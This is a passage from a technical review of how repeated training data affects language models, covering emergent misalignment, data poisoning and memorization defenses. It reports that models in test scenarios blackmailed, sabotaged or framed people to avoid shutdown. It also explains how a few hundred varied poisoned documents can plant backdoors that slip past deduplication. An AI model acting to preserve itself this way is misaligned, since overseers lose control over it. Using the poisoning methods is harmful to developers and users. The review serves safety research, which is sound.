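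Repetition doesn't help with every form of reasoning data. *Zipping the Thought* (2026) tested solutions in compressed formats and found that going from one epoch to 64 on the same 6,000 examples improved results with Composed CoT but worsened them with Implicit CoT. Training once on 384,000 different examples raised accuracy more for both formats than for uncompressed solutions. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the structure and quality of reasoning examples matter more than their number, which is consistent with repetition working well in some cases and badly in others.

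### What happens after further training

Developers often fine-tune a reasoning model again for another purpose. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned*, Sheikh (2026) tested whether reasoning learned from repeated solutions survives this further training. Sheikh trained Qwen3.5 9B, which could already solve 94.7% of the 221 test problems, on its own correct solutions to other problems. One version was trained on 579 solutions about eight times each, and another on 4,480 solutions once each. A third was trained on the same 579 problems as the first, just as often, but with a different solution nearly every time.

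Sheikh then trained all three on tasks unrelated to mathematics. The table shows their accuracy on the test problems before and after three kinds of further training, each applied separately. The last two kinds used three times the original learning rate.

| Solutions used in training | Before | After one epoch of everyday instructions | After a harsher dose of instructions | After training to answer without reasoning |
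|---|---|---|---|---|
| 579, about eight times each | 95.4% | 86.0% | 59.3% | 22.5% |
| 4,480, once each | 94.6% | 94.8% | 94.7% | 94.8% |
| 579 problems, with fresh solutions | 94.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 94.2% |

All three models looked equally good at first, but only the one trained on repeated solutions lost much accuracy afterwards. The third model's result rules out the small number of problems as the cause, so the damage must come from repeating the same texts. The loss ranged from 13 to 61 percentage points across repeated runs with the harsher instructions, but accuracy fell every time, including in two larger models. The 9-billion-parameter model showed no such damage when it had seen each solution only about three times.

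The model had not lost the ability to solve the problems. Five updates of reasoning training, using 160 examples, restored almost all of its accuracy. So did 20 updates on chat responses that showed the format of reasoning but contained almost no mathematics. Mixing a small share of the original solutions into a milder version of the later training prevented the damage. But someone who downloads a model and fine-tunes it usually would not have those solutions, and might not notice the problem until the model failed. All of Sheikh's experiments trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, and full fine-tuning might give different results.

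In the last experiment, Sheikh taught the model to multiply five-digit numbers in base 7 within a limited number of tokens. The model could hardly do this before training, solving 0.2% of the problems. After training, the version that saw repeated solutions solved 37.9%, and the version that saw more solutions once each solved 66.3%. Training on fresh solutions to the same problems gave a result in between. This supports the view that repetition works best for skills a model already has. The experiment tested only one artificial task, but the result resembles those for facts, where a model learning something new also benefits from seeing it in more than one form.

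## Whether repetition changes the behaviours and values a model learns

Repeating a small set of worked solutions can teach a model to reach a conclusion, so repetition clearly affects some behaviours. It is much less clear whether it affects a model's values, such as how readily the model will deceive someone to achieve a goal.

There appears to be no published direct test of whether repetition changes the behaviours and values a model learns. Such a test would train two models on the same corpus, one with its duplicates and one with new text in place of the extra copies, so that both train on the same number of tokens. Both models would then get the same post-training, and researchers would compare how the two assistants behave.

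Even this test could miss an effect, because most heavily repeated web text is boilerplate that has little to do with how an assistant should behave. In a better design, borrowing from Hubble, researchers would write documents that show a certain kind of conduct, such as an AI system hiding a mistake, and insert a randomly chosen number of copies of each. They would also train a comparison model on an equal number of different documents showing the same conduct, to separate the effect of repetition from the effect of seeing more of that conduct.

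The evidence that does exist is indirect. A little of it comes from comparing finished base models, and most of it comes from fine-tuning.

### The two versions of Pythia

The Pythia models come closest to a direct test of how repetition affects a model's behaviours and values. Their developers trained each size twice, once on the Pile and once on a copy of the Pile without near duplicates, so that other researchers could study deduplication. *Pythia* (2023) plots both versions' scores on tasks such as predicting the last word of a passage and answering science questions. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that the deduplicated models memorized less of their training data, but neither comparison measures values.

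The only comparison of anything close to values measures gender bias. Belem, Seshadri and colleagues (2024), in *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-related Language?*, used pairs of sentences that differ only in a pronoun, such as "We appreciate that he's here" and "We appreciate that she's here". They kept only sentences without words that the Pile associates strongly with one gender. A model counts as neutral on a pair if it gives neither sentence more than 1.65 times the probability of the other, and its score is the percentage of pairs on which it is neutral. The table shows how many percentage points higher or lower the deduplicated version of each model scored on three of the five test sets.

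| Model | Short generated sentences (3,701 pairs) | WinoBias (409 pairs) | Winogender (107 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | +6.7 | +7.8 | +2.8 |
| Pythia 160M | −1.4 | −1.5 | −3.7 |
| Pythia 410M | −17.1 | −2.0 | −1.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | −5.5 | −3.7 | −18.7 |
| Pythia 2.8B | +4.6 | −1.5 | −1.9 |
| Pythia 6.9B | +6.5 | −3.9 | +9.4 |
| Pythia 12B | −11.7 | −1.5 | +1.9 |

Belem and colleagues see no consistent trend after deduplication. Some changes look large, but scores also vary widely between models for other reasons. On the short sentences, the standard 6.9-billion-parameter model was neutral on about 12% of pairs and the standard 12-billion-parameter model on about 32%, and neutrality did not rise or fall steadily across the other sizes. Several of the Winogender changes involve only two or three sentence pairs. The results are most consistent on WinoBias, where six of the seven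 models were slightly less neutral after deduplication, but seven models are too few to rule out chance.

Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, compared the standard and deduplicated versions of Pythia 410M on a much simpler behaviour, getting stuck on one token. Starting from two random tokens, a program repeatedly added the model's most likely next token, showing the model only the last two tokens each time. The standard model ended up repeating a single token forever from 46% of the 96 starts, and the deduplicated model from 43%. The most common end point for both was the newline character.

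Vera Zúñiga gives two reasons to draw only limited conclusions from this result. First, the deduplicated Pile has about 207 billion tokens, but models were trained on about 300 billion tokens with either version, so those using the deduplicated version went through it about 1.45 times. They saw fewer copies of the most duplicated documents but more repetition of ordinary ones. Second, Hernandez and colleagues found that the harm from repetition depends on the number of copies, and the duplicates in the Pile may fall outside the harmful range.

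The first problem affects the gender comparison too. Pythia models are also base models, which have had no post-training. A researcher could give both versions the same post-training to make them assistants and then test their behaviour, although models this small would make weak assistants.

### Repeating bad examples in fine-tuning

Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. In a typical experiment, researchers fine-tune a well-behaved assistant on bad financial advice. They then ask it unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and have another model judge whether the answers are harmful.

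Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour without any exact repetition. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,900 examples of bad financial advice, once each, and the model's rate of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 40%. They then added a penalty that stops training from strengthening 20 internal features linked to this misalignment. The strongest penalty kept the rate to 2.8% after one epoch, but misalignment gradually returned when they trained for more epochs on the same examples. They did not train a model for equally long on new examples, so the extra training may matter more than the repetition.

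Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, measured misalignment after each of three epochs, but in a more roundabout experiment. They made one model, the teacher, misaligned by fine-tuning it on narrow bad examples. They then used it to train a well-behaved student model on ordinary prompts, in three ways:

- In standard fine-tuning, the student trains on answers the teacher wrote, after a filter has removed any harmful ones.
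- In off-policy distillation, the student trains on the same answers but learns to match the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next token.
- In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers, and the teacher scores each token.

The table gives the student's percentage of misaligned answers, averaged over teachers trained on four kinds of task.

| Student | Method | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 |
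|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Standard fine-tuning | 31.9 | 33.0 | 33.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Off-policy distillation | 40.2 | 43.0 | 43.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | On-policy distillation | 34.8 | 40.8 | 42.2 |
| Qwen3 14B | Standard fine-tuning | 25.1 | 30.5 | 31.2 |
| Qwen3 14B | Off-policy distillation | 40.8 | 40.1 | 40.7 |
| Qwen3 14B | On-policy distillation | 34.0 | 39.4 | 41.3 |

Most of the misalignment appears in the first epoch. With standard fine-tuning, later epochs add almost nothing in Llama but about six points in Qwen. On-policy distillation is the only method whose later epochs add several points in both models. The student writes new answers in every epoch and only the prompts repeat, so repeated answers can't explain that rise. As in the previous experiment, there was no equally long run on new prompts for comparison.

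Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked at training loss instead of epochs. Across several models and sets of bad examples, lower loss on those examples usually went with more misalignment on unrelated questions. They also fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, to see whether any led to less misalignment elsewhere while the model learned the advice equally well, but none made a meaningful difference.

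Repeating examples lowers the training loss, but a model can lower its loss on bad advice either by learning to give bad advice in general or by memorizing particular answers. Only the first would obviously affect its other behaviour. Zhang and colleagues did not vary the number of copies or separate these two kinds of learning, so this result does not establish that repeating bad examples makes a model worse.

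### Which examples matter

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, came closer to testing repetition itself. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, which made about 45% of its answers misaligned. They then used gradients to estimate how much training on each example contributes to harmful answers on the test questions. To check the estimates, they removed a fifth of the examples and retrained, with 12 runs for each choice of examples.

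| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| A random 20% | About 45% |
| The most influential 20% | About 40% |
| The least influential 20% | Almost 55% |

Removing bad advice can therefore make a model worse if the remaining advice is more influential on average. The results hardly changed when Paulo and colleagues repeated some of the remaining examples to keep training the same length.

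The most influential examples tended to be overconfident and plainly wrong. One told an aspiring copywriter to skip all courses and rely on a spellchecker, while a less influential example recommended a beginner's course to an engineer with 14 years of experience. These qualities explained only part of the difference in influence, and the most influential examples for one model were often not the most influential for another.

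Paulo and colleagues also trained on subsets containing 1% of the data, or 59 examples. One pass over 59 examples makes only about four weight updates, which was not enough to cause much misalignment. They then repeated the examples for about 100 passes to match the number of updates in the full run. Repeating the most influential 1% produced most of the misalignment caused by the full dataset, but repeating the least influential 1% barely raised the rate, even though those examples were bad advice too.

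This is the best available evidence that repeating a few texts can change a model's general behaviour. It also shows that the number of copies matters less than which texts are copied. However, the experiment compares a few influential examples seen many times with thousands of examples of mixed influence seen once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of repetition. A fairer comparison would use thousands of different examples as influential as the top 59, which might produce much more misalignment than the repeated set.

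Models benefit a lot from variety when they learn facts, but 59 examples are enough here, possibly because the model is not learning anything new. Paulo and colleagues mention the theory that fine-tuning strengthens a harmful character that the model had already picked up from its earlier training. If that is right, repetition works here, as it does with reasoning solutions, by drawing out something the model can already do.

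Earlier training could affect how easily bad behaviour spreads. Askin and colleagues tested this with a small model trained from scratch on an artificial language in which every task has two valid kinds of answer. They called one kind aligned and the other misaligned, although neither is harmful. They pretrained the model on a mixture of the two, then trained it to give aligned answers in every subject area. Finally, they fine-tuned it on misaligned answers in one area and measured how far these spread to the others.

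Raising the share of misaligned answers in pretraining from 32.5% to 100% made little difference on the easiest task, where the spread stayed between 15% and 18%. On the hardest task, the spread roughly doubled, from about 7% to 15%. So more exposure to a behaviour in pretraining can leave a model more susceptible to it later, even after alignment training. But the pretraining examples were varied rather than copied, so this is evidence about the effect of how common the behaviour was, not the effect of duplication.

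### Misleading features of the training examples

Some results on emergent misalignment depend on features of the data unrelated to whether the training advice is good or bad. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained Qwen2.5 14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on the risky advice again. The model became misaligned in the first phase. Just 40 safe examples seemed to restore its good behaviour in the second, and further risky advice seemed to have little effect in the third.

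Rao and colleagues later noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and risky advice could again make the model misaligned. They reproduced the original misalignment, so their result casts doubt mainly on claims about how easily it goes away. They tested only one model in detail.

The format of the examples matters too. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that changing examples from requests for advice to coding tasks, or the reverse, greatly reduced misalignment although the content stayed the same. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on chemistry answers from a question-and-answer site and found that even the highest-voted answers caused some broad misalignment, though less than the lowest-voted ones.

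The effect of repetition is hard to test because copying a document 100 times also repeats its length, layout and tone 100 times. If the model's behaviour changes, the cause might be any of these features rather than the conduct the document describes. An experiment would need control documents that match the repeated ones in form and number of copies but show different conduct.

### Narrow training and "Teaching Claude Why"

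The experiments above make models behave worse, while *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts at Anthropic to make them behave better. In 2025 the company had found that AI models in fictional scenarios sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers tried several ways to prevent this, mostly in Claude Sonnet 4, and measured how often the model misbehaved in three kinds of scenario, where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

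The researchers first generated thousands of similar scenarios and trained the model on answers in which the AI did not misbehave. They then trained it on the same kind of scenario with answers that also explained the ethical reasons for the choice. Finally, they used conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice, so the AI itself has nothing to gain.

| Added training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour on the test scenarios |
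|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, good behaviour with reasons | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More scenarios with reasons | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The last two datasets gave about the same result on these tests, although one was 28 times larger. Their results differed in an automated audit covering many other situations. Kutasov and colleagues report that training on scenarios close to the test did not reduce misalignment there, while the model trained on advice conversations had the best overall score. They consider training on near-test scenarios risky because it hides the warning sign without fixing much of the underlying problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on such scenarios, and Claude Opus 4.5 was not. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed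 anyone in the test but still misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

These scenarios are narrow, but each is a different text, so deduplication would keep most of them. Like duplicates, they let the model do well by learning something that applies only to the training examples. Similarly, in Hubble, copies of test questions raised the scores on those questions but did little for others. Deduplication can prevent that by deleting the copies, but it can't make a narrow dataset broader.

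The experiment also doesn't show that dissimilar data is better in itself, because the advice conversations differed in quality too. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution for Claude, the document that sets out its values. Without the rewriting, the advice data left misbehaviour at 19%, hardly better than no extra training, so most of the benefit on the test came from the quality of the answers.

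In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues took a set of harmful requests used in reinforcement learning and, without changing the requests, added more varied background instructions and descriptions of software tools that the model never needed. Models trained on a mix that included these versions improved slightly faster on the test scenarios. Because the requests were identical, this difference is easier to attribute to the added variety.

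Kutasov and colleagues also tested whether a model could learn to recite the constitution without acting on it. They trained models on many documents about the constitution, then on ordinary chat examples. The models that recalled the constitution best also tended to give better answers to open questions about values and to blackmail less often. With a large set of these documents and stories about well-behaved AI, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In a smaller model, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

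The correlation between recall and better conduct is encouraging, but the models with better recall had usually also trained on more text, so it can't show that recall improved their conduct. The documents were also varied, and nobody seems to have tested whether many copies of the constitution alone would have the same effect. The experiments with invented biographies suggest that such copies might mainly teach a model to recite it. The trained models still answered differently when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, which suggests that they had learned some of the material as facts about someone else.

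### Why a fixed number of poisoned documents can be enough

If repeated documents do change a model's behaviour, a larger corpus might not always weaken the effect. Some evidence comes from research on data poisoning, in which an attacker adds documents to the training data to change how a model behaves. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested backdoors, which are behaviours that a model shows only when its input contains a certain trigger. They pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens.

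The number of poisoned documents needed hardly changed with the size of the model or its corpus. Anthropic, which took part in the study, puts the number at 250 for every model size. Davies and Gal (2025), summarizing the study, point out that the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The poisoned documents still worked on the largest model, though they made up a far smaller share of its training data. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning.

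This seems to conflict with Hubble, where the same number of copies caused less recitation in a larger corpus. But Hubble enlarged only the corpus, while the model and the corpus grew together in the comparison that Davies and Gal describe. Larger models need fewer copies to memorize a text, which could roughly cancel out the effect of the larger corpus, as the results of Bordt and colleagues also suggest.

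The two studies also measured different things, a simple backdoor in one and recitation in the other. A simple backdoor connects an unusual trigger with one response. Ordinary text rarely contains the trigger, so training on more of it does little to weaken the connection. Recitation requires dozens of correct tokens in a row, and Eichin and colleagues found that other training data constantly overwrites recited passages. A larger corpus should therefore weaken recitation more than a backdoor.

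The number of documents may also matter. Book passages inserted 256 times had a clear effect even on the Hubble models trained on the larger corpus, and an attack with 250 documents might succeed in both corpora for the same reason. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Souly and colleagues found that the number of documents required stays about the same, not just that 250 is more than enough.

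The two findings are therefore compatible, but neither shows what would happen with a general value such as honesty. Anthropic limits its conclusion to simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviour. Little else in the corpus affects how a model responds to a backdoor trigger, whereas many ordinary documents show people being honest or dishonest. A few hundred documents that favour dishonesty would have to outweigh these, so their share of the data probably matters much more than it does for a backdoor. The fine-tuning results don't contradict this, because the bad examples made up the whole fine-tuning dataset.

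Deduplication offers only limited protection against poisoning. It would delete nearly all of 250 identical poisoned documents, but an attacker could write 250 different documents that share only a short trigger, and a filter that detects long repeated passages would miss them.

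## Training methods that limit memorization

Deduplication misses some repeats, and developers add others on purpose. Using a larger corpus or placing sensitive text early in training weakens the effect of the copies that remain. Xu and colleagues found that moving a passage further from the start of the context window also weakens it. Three other methods change the training procedure. Differential privacy limits how much a model can learn from any one piece of text, and goldfish loss skips some tokens in every passage. Memorization sinks are neurons that collect what is specific to a repeated passage, and developers can switch them off later.

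### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one unit of training data can change the finished model. Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that D contains one extra unit. Training involves chance, so each dataset could produce many different models. Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible models:

P(D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(D′ gives a model in S) + δ

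The same must hold with D and D′ swapped. Smaller values of ε and δ give stronger privacy. For example, S could be all the models that output a certain password. Suppose a model trained without the password has a one-in-a-billion chance of outputting it. If ε is 2, then e^ε is about 7.4, so training on the password can raise this probability to at most 7.4 in a billion, plus δ.

The usual way to get this guarantee is to change how the program computes each weight update:

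- It computes a separate gradient for each sequence in the batch.
- It clips long gradients, shrinking any that exceed a length C down to C.
- It adds up the clipped gradients and adds random noise, whose size is a fixed multiple of C.
- It divides the total by the number of sequences and updates the weights.

Clipping limits how far one sequence can move the weights, and the noise makes a movement of that size hard to detect. The program adds the noise to the total for the batch, so the noise is smaller relative to the total when the batch is larger. Private training therefore needs very large batches, and calculating a separate gradient for each sequence takes extra compute.

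The guarantee covers one unit at a time, so duplicates weaken it. To compare a dataset containing k copies of a text with one containing none, imagine removing the copies one by one. Each removal can change the probability by a factor of e^ε, so all k removals together can change it by:

(e^ε)^k = e^(kε)

Under differential privacy, a guarantee of ε = 2 for a single example weakens to ε = 20 for 10 copies, which lets the probability of an output rise by a factor of e²⁰, or about 485 million. A password with a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing could then appear almost half the time without breaking the guarantee. The allowance δ also grows. This is a worst case, and the real leakage may be far smaller, but ten copies still push the weights in much the same direction ten times while the noise stays the same.

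Extra epochs are less of a problem than duplicates, because the calculation of ε counts every batch that could include a given sequence. It treats a second copy elsewhere in the data as a different sequence, so it doesn't count that repetition.

### VaultGemma

Google trained a 1-billion-parameter model with differential privacy from the start and described it in *VaultGemma* (2025). At its release, it was the largest open model pretrained entirely with differential privacy. The guarantee (ε = 2, δ = 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰) applies to individual sequences of 1,024 tokens. Each of the 100,000 updates used about 518,000 sequences, or 530 million tokens, compared with 17 million tokens in the largest batches for the 70-billion-parameter Apertus model.

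Google's researchers created some duplicates themselves by sampling documents from better sources more often, up to seven times each, though fewer than three times for most sources. They say that the guarantee treats these repeats as separate units. For a sequence with seven copies, the bound on ε rises to 14, so a one-in-a-billion event could happen about once in 800 cases. Any copies that deduplication missed would raise the bound further. A long document also fills several sequences, so a name that recurs throughout it has weaker protection than a name that appears once.

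To test for memorization, the researchers prompted the model with 50 tokens from each of about a million training passages. It never reproduced the next 50 tokens, either exactly or with up to 10% of the text changed. Every earlier Gemma model they tested had memorized a detectable amount. This result is good evidence about typical training text but little evidence about heavily repeated text, which is rare in such a sample. Google does not report results by how many times a passage appeared in the training data.

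VaultGemma's privacy protection greatly reduced its performance. The table compares its scores, in percent, with those of an ordinary Gemma model of the same size and those of GPT-2, which dates from 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-Easy) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing the likeliest continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
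| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Some of the gap may come from VaultGemma's use of Gemma 2's older data and training recipe. But one would expect the large drop on trivia from a method that limits learning from individual texts.

*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) examines this loss of factual knowledge in more detail. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including 124 on AI topics that mostly postdated its original training. They then had it write articles on those topics and checked each claim against the real article. Before fine-tuning, 32.9% of its claims were correct. Ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 37.7%, but private fine-tuning gave only 33.8% with ε = 16 and 31.6% with ε = 8. The privately trained models made false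 statements where they had failed to learn the facts, rather than leaving those facts out.

In another experiment, Ramesh and colleagues controlled how often each fact appeared. A privately trained model learned a fact only after it had recurred several times, and under stricter privacy settings it did not learn facts even at much higher frequencies. Clipping and noise do not distinguish a widely published date from a widely copied phone number, so repetition helps a private model learn useful facts but also weakens the protection of secrets.

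### Goldfish loss

Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs*, proposed a much cheaper method. The program leaves a fixed, random-looking selection of tokens out of the loss:

goldfish loss(x) = −(1/K) × Σ Gₜ × log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

Gₜ is 0 for a dropped token and 1 for any other, and K is the number of tokens kept. The model still processes the dropped tokens as context for later ones, but it isn't trained to predict them at those positions. To reproduce the passage later, it has to predict each dropped token from general patterns of language. One wrong prediction is often enough to make the output diverge from the passage.

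Hans and colleagues illustrate the effect with a calculation. A model that gives each memorized token a probability of 0.999 would reproduce a 256-token passage 77% of the time. If training drops a third of the tokens and the model guesses each of those with a probability of 0.95, the figure falls to 1%. For a 16-token passage, it falls only from 98% to 75%, so the method protects long passages much better than short ones.

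The program must drop the same tokens from every copy. If it dropped a random quarter each time, a given token would be missing from all of ten copies only about once in a million cases, and the model would learn the whole passage. The program therefore hashes the tokens just before each position, 13 in the main version, and drops the token at that position if the hash falls below a threshold. The same 13 tokens always lead to the same choice, so the program doesn't need a list of duplicates.

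The number of tokens in the hash is a compromise. With only seven, the model might never learn to finish "the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power", because the program could drop "Power" every time the phrase appears. With more tokens in the hash, a small difference between two copies changes more of the choices about which tokens to drop.

Hans and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for 100 epochs on 100 Wikipedia articles. It memorized 84 of them word for word with ordinary loss, but none with goldfish loss that left out a quarter of the tokens when computing the loss. They also trained smaller models on 20 billion tokens that included 2,000 Wikipedia passages repeated 50 times. When goldfish loss left out a quarter or a third of the tokens, these models' output overlapped with the passages about as much as the output of a model that had never seen them. With a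 quarter left out, 81% of the models' first departures from the original text came at a token left out of the loss.

The main drawback is that the model learns from fewer tokens. If training drops a quarter of them, a model has to read 26.7 billion tokens to learn from 20 billion. The method also offers no formal guarantee. One membership inference attack still identified more than 60% of the training passages while wrongly flagging only one in a thousand other passages. An attacker who searched through 30 candidate continuations at a time could recover more text than ordinary greedy decoding did, unless training had dropped a third of the tokens.

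Goldfish loss can't remove text that a model has already memorized. *Democratizing AI* (2025) describes further training models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters on repeated Wikipedia text. Dropping half of the tokens from the loss reduced recitation to about the level for text left out of this training. Recitation still rose slightly in the larger model, probably because it had memorized the dropped tokens during its original pretraining.

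### Goldfish loss in the Apertus models

The Swiss developers of Apertus used goldfish loss throughout pretraining, on 15 trillion tokens. They dropped only 2% of tokens from the loss, choosing which to drop based on the 50 tokens before each one. To test the method, they inserted book passages into the training data up to 128 times each. They then prompted the models with 500 tokens from a passage and compared the next 500 tokens generated with the original. The table shows the results from *Apertus* for the 70-billion-parameter model. The overlap score runs from 0 to 1, and unrelated passages score about 0.18.

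| Copies | Overlap, greedy decoding | Overlap, sampling | Longest exact match, greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.178 | 0.175 | 5 tokens |
| 8 | 0.183 | 0.175 | 5 tokens |
| 32 | 0.185 | 0.180 | 5 to 6 tokens |
| 128 | 0.188 | 0.180 | 6 to 7 tokens |

On average, 128 copies had almost no effect on recitation, but goldfish loss may not be the only reason. In 15 trillion tokens, 128 copies are a smaller share of the text than one copy would be in the 83 billion tokens that Xu and colleagues used. The developers also inserted all the copies in the first 12 trillion tokens, so the model had plenty of later training in which it could forget them.

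A smaller experiment by the same team is more convincing. They trained models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on 83 billion tokens, once with ordinary loss and once with goldfish loss. Goldfish loss kept the overlap low at every size, though it rose slightly in the largest model at the highest copy counts. It did not consistently worsen performance. For example, perplexity on Wikipedia was slightly worse with goldfish loss in the smallest model (18.96, against 18.71 with ordinary loss) but better in the largest (12.44 against 13.15).

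Near duplicates are the method's main weakness. Of the 10,672 inserted passages, the Apertus models closely reproduced 22, not counting tables, lists and other formulaic text. All 22 came from works with many other copies on the web, such as Shakespeare's plays, Keats's poems, the Bible and the US Constitution. The inserted versions had a line break about every 21 tokens, while web versions often break lines elsewhere. A 50-token window always includes at least one of these breaks, so the program left out different tokens in the two versions, and the model could learn from one version the tokens missing from the other.

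Any small edit has this effect on the 50 tokens that follow it, so a near duplicate with an edit every 50 tokens would undo nearly all of the protection. By Shilov and colleagues' measurements, such a copy also contributes strongly to memorization. Hans and colleagues recommend standardizing the text before hashing it, which should help with spaces and line breaks but would not help with changed words. A shorter window would limit the damage from each edit, at the risk of blocking more common phrases.

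### Memorization sinks

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, took a different approach, which lets the model memorize repeated text but keeps the memory in a known place. They divide the neurons in each feed-forward layer, the part of the model that does much of the storing, into two groups. In their small-scale experiments, 70% are shared neurons, which are active for every text, and 30% are sinks. Training then works as follows:

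- Every sequence gets an identifier, and all copies of a sequence get the same one.
- The identifier determines which 30% of the sinks are active while the model trains on that sequence. The rest are off.
- After training, the developer switches off all the sinks.

The method relies on the forgetting that Eichin and colleagues observed in Pythia, where training on ordinary text keeps overwriting what the model has memorized. This overwriting continues in the shared neurons, but each sink is active for only some of the texts, so other training disturbs it less and the memory can build up there. Once the sinks help predict a passage well, little loss remains, so training does little to store the passage in the shared neurons. The shared neurons still learn what the passage has in common with other text, because many different sequences reinforce it.

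Ghosal and colleagues also tried a simpler version, without success. Repeated text updated only one set of neurons, and all other text updated only another. The model learned more slowly because most of its neurons learned nothing from the repeated text. Removing the neurons trained on repeated text then made the model's predictions worse, because the other neurons had come to depend on them. Neurons depend less on sinks because each sink is often off during training.

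In a small test, Ghosal and colleagues trained models on 20,000 children's stories plus 100 others repeated 128 times each. Ordinary training brought the loss on the repeated stories close to zero. The model trained with sinks, once they were switched off, had about two-thirds the loss of a model that had not memorized those stories, so some memorization remained. On new stories, it did about as well as the model with ordinary training and better than one trained without the repeated stories.

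Ghosal and colleagues also trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters on 1 billion and 2 billion tokens of mostly web text, with some repeated stories. Switching off the sinks closed at least half of the gap between the loss on the repeated stories and the loss on new ones. On new stories, the models performed as well as ordinarily trained ones and at least as well as a model that saw each story once. The method could therefore suit developers who deliberately repeat good text and want to keep the benefit. However, the models are small, and the researchers measured loss rather than whether the models recited the stories. They leave for future work whether an attacker could still extract the text.

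### Which methods still protect missed copies

A missed copy matters even if the data contains many others. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-2 was trained on eight copies of a passage and sometimes on a ninth. An attacker trying to tell whether the ninth copy was included scored 0.74, where 0 is guessing and 1 is certainty, so the ninth copy still had a detectable effect on the model.

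| Method | Missed exact copy | Missed near duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| Deduplication | No protection | No protection |
| Differential privacy | Protected, but the bound on ε grows with each copy | The same |
| Goldfish loss | The same tokens dropped, after the first 13 or 50 | Different tokens dropped after each edit |
| Memorization sinks | Different sinks active, so memory can spread to the shared neurons | The same |

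Memorization sinks depend on finding the copies almost as much as deduplication does. When Ghosal and colleagues randomly changed the identifiers of some copies, the method still worked with 10% of the identifiers wrong but largely failed with 50% wrong. Near duplicates would probably cause more errors than that unless the developer had already grouped them.

For long passages with many exact copies, goldfish loss gives the best protection, because its choice of tokens does not depend on how many copies there are or whether anyone has found them. Differential privacy is better for text with only a few copies, including near duplicates. With ε = 2, if an event would have a one-in-a-billion chance without the text, two copies raise the upper bound on its probability to about 55 in a billion, and four copies raise it to about 3 in a million. By ten copies, the guarantee is very weak. Deduplicating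 first makes differential privacy much more useful, since every copy removed lowers the bound.

Short secrets that appear on several different pages are the hardest case. If an access key is ten tokens long, dropping 2% of tokens leaves it untouched 82% of the time. If the surrounding text differs between pages, the program also drops different tokens on each page. Sinks would not help either, because the pages would have different identifiers. Differential privacy would still limit what the model learns from each page, but for a key on ten pages the limit is again 20. Developers therefore still need to search for such keys directly.

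## Removing or blocking memorized text after training

If a finished model recites a novel or a password, deduplicating the training data helps only if the developer trains the model again. Otherwise, the developer can block the text from reaching users or change the model's weights. Changing the weights may only teach the model not to output the text, without removing it. If the text has been removed, the model should behave like one that never trained on it, even after further training.

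### Output filters

An output filter checks what a model generates and blocks anything that matches the training data. Ippolito and colleagues built a strict one, called MemFree, that works while the model is generating:

- Beforehand, a program finds every sequence of ten tokens that occurs at least ten times in the training data and records them in a Bloom filter.
- Each time the model chooses a token, the program checks whether that token and the nine before it form a recorded sequence.
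- If they do, the program sets that token's probability to zero, and the model has to choose another.

The model therefore can't output any recorded sequence, but it can still output a close copy, because the filter forces it to change only one token in ten. In tests on the GPT-Neo models, MemFree made the output much less similar to the training text, but some outputs were still nearly identical to the original, with a spelling mistake, different punctuation or "&" instead of "and".

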